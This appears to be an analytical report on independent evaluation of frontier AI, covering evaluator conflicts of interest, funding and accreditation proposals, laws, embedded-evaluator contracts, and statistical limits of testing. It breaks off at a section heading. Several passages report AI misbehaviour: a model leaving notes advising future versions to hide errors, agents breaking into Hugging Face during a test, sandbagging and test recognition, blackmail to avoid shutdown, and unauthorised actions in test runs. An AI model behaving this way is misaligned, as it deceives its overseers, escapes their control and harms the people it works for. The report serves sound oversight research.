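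This reasoning about incentives should apply to AI evaluators as well as to pollution auditors, but the size of the effect may differ. Pollution has a unit and a legal limit, and a back-checker can repeat the measurement at the same chimney. In AI evaluation, two competent teams can get different results from the same model because one was better at drawing out its abilities, so a mismatch would not prove that anyone lied. Back-checks in AI would work best on simpler matters, such as whether the published results match the logs and whether the evaluator followed its plan.

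Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. There are only a few frontier developers, and few outsiders may have the skills to test for some dangers, so a random draw would offer little variety. The Gujarat plants were legally required to accept an audit, whereas a developer in a voluntary scheme can refuse an evaluator it dislikes. The researchers also introduced their changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the central payment might get much less than the full effect.

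### What AEF-1 requires

AI evaluators have so far relied mainly on rules they write for themselves, such as the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard and its checklist, which cover one evaluation at a time.

Section 2.2 requires that the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." This rules out an evaluator that the developer owns or runs. It does not cover control by a rival of the developer, and Bak-Coleman gives an example of why that matters. In November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire, an AI research company, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement on that basis. The public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

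The ban on financial control also applies to payment, but it is debatable how much payment amounts to control. A single fee probably does not, but a developer that supplies most of an evaluator's income probably has some control. The AI Evaluator Forum is more definite in its open letter of September 2026. It rules out pay that depends on findings and says embedded evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers.

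Section 2.4 requires clear disclosure of conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The standard is stricter about shares. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it strongly recommends that people withdraw from an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company.

AEF-1 calls editorial control "analytic autonomy". Adan and colleagues explain that the evaluator must control the scope, the methods and the presentation of results. The standard also requires that the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the model and has enough computing power and time for exploratory tests. These conditions matter for independence because an evaluator with complete editorial freedom but only two days of access will have little to publish.

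### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in November that the Forum's members are too close to the industry for the public to trust them. According to him, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, which fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. He takes his test from METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose policy is to consider whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of the conflicts of interest. He suggests that few people would accept a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco.

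His December post gave real examples of gaps in AEF-1's employment check. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". He got this from the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. He also cites a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and was later credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI. The checklist did not mention the researcher's recent employment. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 could adopt a similar period and add a question about job talks, and it is hard to see a good argument against either change.

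The criticism about donors is harder to answer. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* gives him some support, since it found funding more concentrated among a small set of recurring sources than chance would produce. However, he documents ties and does not show that a donor changed a finding. Nearly every alternative funder has interests too, including governments that want their own AI companies to succeed. Disclosing major donors' holdings would be a reasonable minimum and would take little effort.

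His point about future access is the most serious. An evaluator who wants to be invited back next year has a reason to be lenient this year. Disclosure cannot solve this because almost every evaluator wants to return, so the same sentence would appear in every report and readers would learn nothing from it about any particular one. The only real solution is to have someone other than the developer decide who is invited back.

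The Forum does not appear to have published a reply. After the November post, people involved in the project contacted Bak-Coleman and pointed him to AEF-1, which prompted the December post. He had expected critics to object that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former AI company employees have sold their shares, and he answered in advance that his concern was with the structure, whatever the intentions of the people in it.

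### Proposals for funding, assignment and accreditation

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed that leading developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the evaluators. They suggested that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies then spending $19 billion to $100 billion. This is similar to what large US companies pay for financial audits. Evaluators would also rotate after a set period. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) likewise favours rotation to reduce familiarity and capture, though each new team has to learn the company's systems.

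A voluntary fund has an obvious weakness, because companies can stop paying. Kalkar and colleagues point to the board that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms. Meta gave the board's trust $130 million at the start, and the trust's trustees stand between the company and the board members, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. Their own proposal makes payment a legal duty, as it already is for the fees that fund the US regulator of company auditors. It would work as follows:

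1. A designation body decides which evaluators are qualified, and for what kinds of work.
2. A separately governed fund administrator collects fees from the companies.
3. Evaluators bid for an assignment by submitting a test plan.
4. A committee rejects bids that fall short on competence or security, and only then compares costs.
5. The company may object to the chosen evaluator only over a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications.
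6. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

Part of the fund would pay for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. The designation body would also review some evaluations at random, along with high-stakes cases and those that drew credible complaints. Of all the proposals, this one comes closest to Gujarat's back-checks. Some of the people who wrote it work for evaluation organisations, which could benefit from a compulsory fund, but the design follows the evidence fairly well.

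The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* proposes giving similar tasks to a federal body that accredits auditors and assigns them to audits. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, so the government should oversee private auditors rather than do the testing itself. The fees would be voluntary, which makes the plan easier to pass but less useful, since a developer with something to hide could stay out.

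Accreditation addresses competence more than conflicts of interest. Kalkar and colleagues borrow an idea from forensic laboratories, where supervisors can secretly add test cases with known answers to routine work. They also want evaluators to be accredited separately for each type of work, so that an expert on classroom tutoring software would not automatically qualify to assess hacking ability. Neither the criteria nor the institutions for accrediting AI evaluators currently exist, although the EU's AI Office has held a workshop on the subject, which the European Commission covers in *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Even a good accreditation system would not solve the problem of evaluators being paid by the companies they evaluate. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's leading accounting firms when it approved Enron's books, and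 Koivula and Tlaie note that it was also earning millions in consulting fees from Enron.

In 2026 AVERI, a research institute on AI auditing, proposed a scale for how strong a conclusion an audit can support. Its AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous verification that should hold up even against deception. According to a summary on the security company blog RockCyber, AVERI wants audits of frontier AI to meet at least AAL-1 and the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon, but considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Companies can now use the same words to describe an audit based on confidential records and one based on public documents. The scale would help readers tell the two apart, though they would still need to know who chose the auditor.

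### Where the law requires an outsider

Much AI law accepts self-assessment. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of most of the high-risk systems it lists, including hiring tools, check their own compliance. California's SB 53 also doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice must have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, in addition to running their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as a suitable model that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. The second is when the company searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the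 extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The company makes the initial judgement in both cases, and the second exception could apply quite often while qualified evaluators are scarce.

Illinois has the firmest requirement for independent evaluation in the United States. Under SB 315, as Kalkar and colleagues summarise it, large frontier developers must undergo an annual independent audit on catastrophic risks from 2028. Auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developers, but the law does not name an authority to decide who qualifies. If a developer chooses and pays its auditor, someone will have to decide what counts as financial independence.

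California has done almost the reverse. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate verification organisations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations will need this designation by 2028 to use the title, but the bill does not require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind the auditor bills, has herself pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, Jefferson Public Radio reported. A law that combined Illinois's duty with California's vetting would be better than either state's law alone.

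Connecticut's 2026 pilot programme will approve up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. This gives companies a reason to volunteer for evaluation, but it also makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them.

A requirement to hire an outside evaluator can also achieve very little if lawmakers define it badly. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* says the law's scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour.

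Two proposals in Congress would make checks more frequent. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by organisations licensed by the Department of Commerce. A discussion draft from June 2026 also proposes checks twice a year, but it would protect the evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Some protection makes sense, because a developer could otherwise suppress a bad finding by threatening to sue. As drafted, though, the immunity would also cover an evaluator who carelessly passed a dangerous model.

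## Evaluators working inside AI companies: access, contracts and publication

No law in force requires a developer to let outside evaluators work inside the company. They can do so only if the developer agrees, and their contract largely determines what they can find out and how much of it becomes public.

The usual alternative is a short test just before a model's release. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test its Astra model and got four. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. More time would help, but the evaluator would still see only the finished model. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, argues that tests of the final version cannot adequately assess scheming, in which a model secretly works towards aims its developer does not share. It wants outsiders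 to examine the training as well, including the rewards the model received, the versions saved along the way and how the developer responded to warning signs. One such sign, published by OpenAI, was that its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training that advised future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

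### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow AI progress. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that he made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

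"Employee-like access" is too vague to check, because a salesperson and the head of a safety team see very different things. Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter, with five conditions that are more exact:

1. Companies should use independent evaluators that keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and have no other significant business with the companies.
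2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should keep non-disclosure agreements narrow, let evaluators speak directly to the board, and have only a limited time to redact. The permitted grounds are intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
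4. Evaluators should have protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The only exceptions should protect the data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories say their list of conditions is incomplete. It leaves out two important ones: protecting company employees who talk to evaluators, and requiring the company to respond to what the evaluators find.

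### What the two companies signed

In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both initially sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open in the talks, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

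| Evaluator and company | Task | Team and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Six people; no end date reported | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and METR can criticise them in public |
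| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people; four months | Agreed models and periods; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, including of evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Not reported | Saved versions of the model, plus training and monitoring records from that run | Terms not reported |
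| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Selected models, tests, results and researchers | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training by studying what happens inside the model | Not reported | Model internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

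Anthropic came close to what Amodei had promised, though with only one evaluator. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reported that the METR team has company laptops, office space and internal tools "on a par" with those of Anthropic's risk assessors. However, the team is not allowed to see model architecture. This ban goes beyond the exceptions in the evaluators' letter, unless Anthropic's own risk assessors cannot see the architecture either. Anthropic says it imposed the ban because evaluators may also work for its rivals. According to Clubic, the company generally tries to share architecture after an internal review when a question depends on it.

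OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, welcomed the four agreements and praised the choice of evaluators, but argued that their access is nothing like an employee's. The engagements are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. He also objected that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the one in July when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test.

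OpenAI says in its defence that embedded evaluation has no standards yet. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. She has a point, because its assessors can now see source code, training data and monitoring systems where their task requires it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described third-party assessments as evaluations of models. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI offered less than its chief executive had promised. OpenAI's announcement of the agreements cited its commitments under the White House accord and, according to Mowshowitz,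 did not mention Altman's pledge.

### Choosing the evaluator and agreeing the contract

In an embedded evaluation, the company chooses who will examine it, and it could choose a firm that depends on its business. Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it announced an embedded partnership in mid-September. The two companies already had a large commercial partnership, under which Accenture was to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude and set up a business group dedicated to Anthropic's products. This looks like the "other significant commercial business" that the letter's first condition rules out. NPR found that neither company's press release had addressed the conflict.

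The letter's wording is useful because it covers the whole organisation, while many evaluators have conflict rules only for individuals. Apollo Research, for example, bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. A rule like this would do little about a consultancy that earns fees from the company through another department. Goodfire is a less clear case. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

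After a company chooses an evaluator, the two negotiate terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can nearly dictate terms. The OpenAI agreements support his claim. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted six weeks of limited access, with no right to publish results about internal-only models. These terms fall well short of the letter's, though Transluce may reasonably think that a limited first assessment is better than none.

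None of the published accounts of the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements mentions protection against lawsuits or against losing the contract after an unflattering report. Evaluators with plenty of money from other sources can take more risks. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but money cannot replace lost access to a company's models. Kokotajlo proposes that the law require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

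The company needs protection too, because an evaluator could leak the company's methods to a competitor, deliberately or by being hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Anthropic's contract binds the six evaluators to confidentiality and keeps their work from other METR staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. These limits seem a better safeguard than control over publication, because they restrict access to the company's secrets without restricting what the public can learn about risk.

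### Access and the claims to check

A company can give evaluators plenty of material and still withhold what matters most. One remedy is to start with specific claims and ask what evidence would disprove each one. Apollo Research proposed an approach like this on 30 September 2026, in which evaluators try to verify or refute a developer's safety claims. Its agreement with OpenAI applies the approach to four claims about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the controls on it. The tests in the right-hand column are examples of what could refute each claim and do not come from the agreement.

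| OpenAI's claim | What could refute it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training records in which the model earned rewards for evading a control |
| Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not provoke subversion | A new test that does provoke it |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | One confirmed attempt in the company's records |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | A case of subversion that OpenAI's monitoring misses |

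This is a good design because a company cannot satisfy it with general assurances. It also shows which evidence the evaluator needs. Someone who can only query the finished model might test the second claim, but could learn little about the first or third. Apollo will therefore get training data, reasoning traces, rewards and saved versions of selected models.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If a model can hide the reasoning behind subversion, internal records with no sign of subversion are much weaker evidence that none occurred. Apollo plans to cover what training encouraged in its first report, and both claims and the evaluations in its second.

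But a list of claims also restricts the investigation. Apollo can examine only the agreed claims, models and periods, so it could miss a serious problem in a model outside the agreement. METR has more freedom in its OpenAI assignment, where it will set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments, but the assignment covers only a single training run. A better contract would let the evaluator test the company's claims and spend part of its time on whatever else looks suspicious.

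Companies can also withhold material within the agreed scope. OpenAI may do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), but it agreed not to hide data simply because they were unfavourable. Evaluators would struggle to detect a breach of that promise, since they cannot judge the motive for withholding something they have never seen. The contract should require the company to list what it withheld and give a reason for each item. Apollo will at least report which questions it could not assess.

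Even evaluators with complete access have limited time. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replied that those banks have whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Still, evaluators used to have far fewer people. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research sent one researcher each, for about six person-weeks in total. Apollo's six people will have four months, or more than 100 person-weeks.

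### Interviews with staff

Evaluators learn things from staff that documents leave out. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received non-public evidence in the form of existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). The existing documents are probably the hardest to slant, because staff wrote them before any evaluator asked for them. But an evaluator may not know which documents to request until an employee mentions one.

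The two companies differ most on assessors' access to employees. Anthropic's employees may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, except for the excluded categories. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest people. If any other employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots." She also said only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees at all.

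OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to interview people who are not on the approved list. That helps with ordinary questions, but not when an employee wants to report a problem without the company knowing, because the request itself identifies the employee to the company.

OpenAI's staff have some reason to be cautious with evaluators. Mowshowitz quotes three safety researchers whom the company had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. He argues that the firings, justified or not, could discourage others from talking to evaluators. All three researchers consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise. One, Mikita Balesni, said he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why those conversations were happening at all. Fired employees may judge a company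 harshly, but the published terms support these researchers' main complaint about access.

A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This is sensible because an employee can be wrong or repeat a rumour, but it also lets OpenAI keep accurate, awkward statements out of the report by declining to confirm them. The contract limits the damage by allowing Apollo to tell readers that OpenAI declined and how this affects Apollo's conclusions. Employees remain unprotected. A standard could fix that by giving them a confidential channel to evaluators and prohibiting the company from punishing anyone who uses it in good faith.

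### Redaction and publication

Before publication, the company reviews the draft for confidential material. It could use this review to remove the evidence for an unfavorable finding but leave the finding itself, so readers could not judge whether the finding is sound.

The METR and Redwood pilot at OpenAI had weak terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms are better because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's terms for the embedded METR team are better still, because a list of categories fixed in advance is easier to check than a promise not to redact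 out of bad motives.

However, METR's report of 5 November on Anthropic shows how little a right to comment on redactions may achieve. The report came from a separate project that began before the embedding arrangement. From 12 August to 29 October, METR used internal data and staff interviews to study whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal.

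Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a reply that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. A regulator or second evaluator bound to secrecy could still read the full report and state publicly whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

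Redaction is not always this damaging. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, opens with a statement that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Every embedded evaluation should include such a statement, because it reveals no company secrets and warns readers when important evidence is missing.

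The embedded team at Anthropic had apparently not published any findings by early November, and the OpenAI agreements date only from mid-November. The team's first report will test Anthropic's promise better than the announcement did. Anthropic's redaction categories are narrower than the general right to redact that it used on the November report. But it also treats details of training and computing power as commercially sensitive, so the same dispute could come up again.

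### The company's response

After the pilot at OpenAI, the company told METR and Redwood that it had fixed every weakness they found in the safeguards it was using. The two organisations said they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders had only the company's word for them. A contract could prevent this by giving the evaluators a few days of renewed access, after a fixed period, to repeat the attacks that had worked.

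A finding may also call for more than a technical repair. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the November report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against that policy. So the company will judge for itself whether it has crossed its own threshold, although METR has seen much of the same data. The Forum's letter demands that evaluators have a direct line to the board. If METR and Anthropic disagree, evaluators with that access could at least put their case to people with the authority to overrule the company's managers.

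## What a test result can and cannot show

Even an evaluator with full access to a company has to infer from a limited number of tests how a model will behave in use. In September 2026, after AI companies had promised to let evaluators in, Brookings asked how anyone could ensure that the results would be useful. Access lets an evaluator collect evidence, but that evidence often supports a much narrower claim than the one the company or the regulator cares about.

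### From a safety claim to a conclusion

Suppose a company claims that its coding agent will not act outside the task a customer gives it. An evaluator gives the agent 100 programming tasks on an isolated computer and records every unauthorised action. The agent takes none, and the company concludes that it is safe to sell.

Each step leaves something out. To turn the claim into a test, the evaluator has to decide whether acting outside the task includes deleting a stray file or only something as serious as breaking into another computer. The hundred tasks cover a small part of what customers will ask for. The scorer may overlook an unauthorised action, and "safe to sell" covers dangers that the test didn't examine, such as customers using the agent for hacking.

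Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. Its example is a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result does not show that the system reasons like an expert mathematician, because expert reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which the problems do not measure.

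The right test depends on the kind of claim being made. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do, claims about how well its safeguards hold, and comparisons between models. A fair comparison requires the same conditions for every model, but to measure the most a model can do, an evaluator should use whatever setup suits that model best. A regulator who reads a comparison score as the limit of a model's ability will probably underestimate the model.

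### Weak elicitation

A low score on a dangerous task is reassuring only if the evaluator tried hard to get a high one. The score depends heavily on computing time and on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry after mistakes. OpenAI cites a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the units of text a model processes, improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so even that score was only a lower bound on the model's ability. A company that wants a low score could get one by stopping the test early, without falsifying anything.

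The wording of a question can also change a model's score. Apollo Research cites a 2023 finding that small changes in question format shifted the accuracy of some open models by up to 76 percentage points. Newer models may be less sensitive, but a test that relies on one badly chosen prompt can still miss an ability.

A low success rate may also give too much reassurance, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt costs $20 and works 1% of the time, a success costs $2,000 on average, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators consider reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate.

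A model sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to ability. It may refuse the task, or a missing file may make the task impossible. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about ambiguous tasks and broken harnesses. Someone has to read a sample of the failed attempts before taking them as reassurance that the model lacks the ability.

### Unrealistic settings

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative about anything beyond the setting of the test. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, gives an example from software development, where an agent's success on a programming test had not translated into time saved at work. In an earlier randomised trial by METR, people took longer to finish their programming tasks when they used AI tools, although they had been expected to be faster.

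Singapore's AI safety institute recommends testing the whole product in conditions close to real use, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). But realism makes results less precise. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a model to a full system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation at each step. An evaluator may have to choose between a precise answer about an artificial setting and a rough answer about a realistic one. For a decision about release, the rough answer is usually more useful, provided the evaluator reports how uncertain it is.

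Test results can also depend on language, since safeguards that work in English may fail in another language. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists testing across languages and cultures among the points on which government institutes agree. A global standard that accepted English-only results would leave most of the world's users with weaker evidence that safeguards work in their languages.

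### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. It indicated to the model that a high score might cause OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 99.6% to 100%, so its behaviour gave little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.

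OpenAI reports both results and treats the second as a reason for caution about the first, which seems right. A model that recognises a test has not necessarily changed its behaviour. Still, Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could appear harmless in tests and then act differently in use. Running more tests of the same kind would not help, because if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the extra runs would only measure that behaviour more precisely.

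Training can produce a similar problem without any deception. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on published alignment tests. Gasser et al. (2026) connect this to Goodhart's law in *AI's Measurement Trap*: people who optimise a measure tend to lose sight of what it was meant to track. Evaluators can respond by keeping some tests secret, replacing them often, and examining a model's reasoning and internal workings along with its answers.

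### Models that change after the test

A score applies to one version of a model with particular tools, instructions and safeguards. If the company later gives the agent access to email or loosens a filter, the old score no longer describes the product in use. Evaluators cannot repeat every test after each small change, so a standard could require a short fixed set of tests after minor updates and a full evaluation after any change to the training, tools or safeguards that could affect the original result.

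Tests of the final version can also come too late. They would have for the July attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a perfectly realistic test provides little information about rare failures unless it includes a very large number of runs. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. After 100 runs without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3%. Dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same result.

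| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | about 30,000 |
| 1,000 | about 0.3% | about 3,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3 million | about 0.0001% | about 1 |

After 3,000 clean runs, the test cannot rule out a failure rate that would mean a thousand failures a day, but this bound is not a prediction, and the true rate could be zero. How much a thousand failures a day would matter depends on their kind, since badly formatted spreadsheets would be a nuisance but attempts to break into other companies' computers would be intolerable.

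The calculation also assumes that each run provides new information. Suppose an evaluator reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 30 scenarios 100 times each. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the scenario, the evaluator has in effect tested only 30 cases, and the upper bound on the share of scenarios that cause failures is nearly 10%. The bound also applies only to uses that resemble the tests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who searches for unusual inputs that make the model fail.

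A pre-release test that samples ordinary use cannot realistically show that failures are rarer than one in a million, and a standard should not require a company to claim that it does. Evaluators can find failures more efficiently by deliberately searching for the conditions most likely to cause them. After release, a million uses a day quickly provide a large enough sample, but this helps only if the company's monitoring can recognise failures.

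### Ten failures in 122 runs

In August 2026 AISI reported unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%, and true rates anywhere in that range would fit the result reasonably well. The interval is wide, but it is enough to reject a claim that such actions occur in fewer than 1% of runs under the same conditions.

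AISI's test conditions were unusual, so the 8.2% rate may not match the rate in ordinary use. The interval accounts for chance variation across the 122 runs, but not for differences between those runs and ordinary use. If the conditions gave the model more opportunity or reason to overstep, the test rate would be higher than customers should expect. The rate in use could also be higher than 8.2% if the model recognised the test and behaved more carefully. Multiplying 8.2% by a million daily uses therefore doesn't give a reliable estimate of 82,000 incidents a day. The ten runs do show that the behaviour is possible, and the company then has to explain what prevents it elsewhere.

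People have misread alarming test results before. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave models access to the emails of a fictional user who planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that most coverage failed to emphasise that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and tried repeatedly to get it. AISI had criticised much research of this type in July 2025 for lacking hypotheses and control conditions. The researchers replied that extreme scenarios reveal what a model will do in some circumstances. That defence is fair as long as nobody quotes the result as a measure of how often models do this in everyday use.

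A control condition would make a result like AISI's easier to interpret. The evaluator could run the same tasks with one feature changed, for instance by removing the pressure to finish quickly but keeping the opportunity to overstep. If the unsanctioned actions disappeared, the company would know what to fix, and customers would know which uses to avoid.

### Why scoring rules must come first

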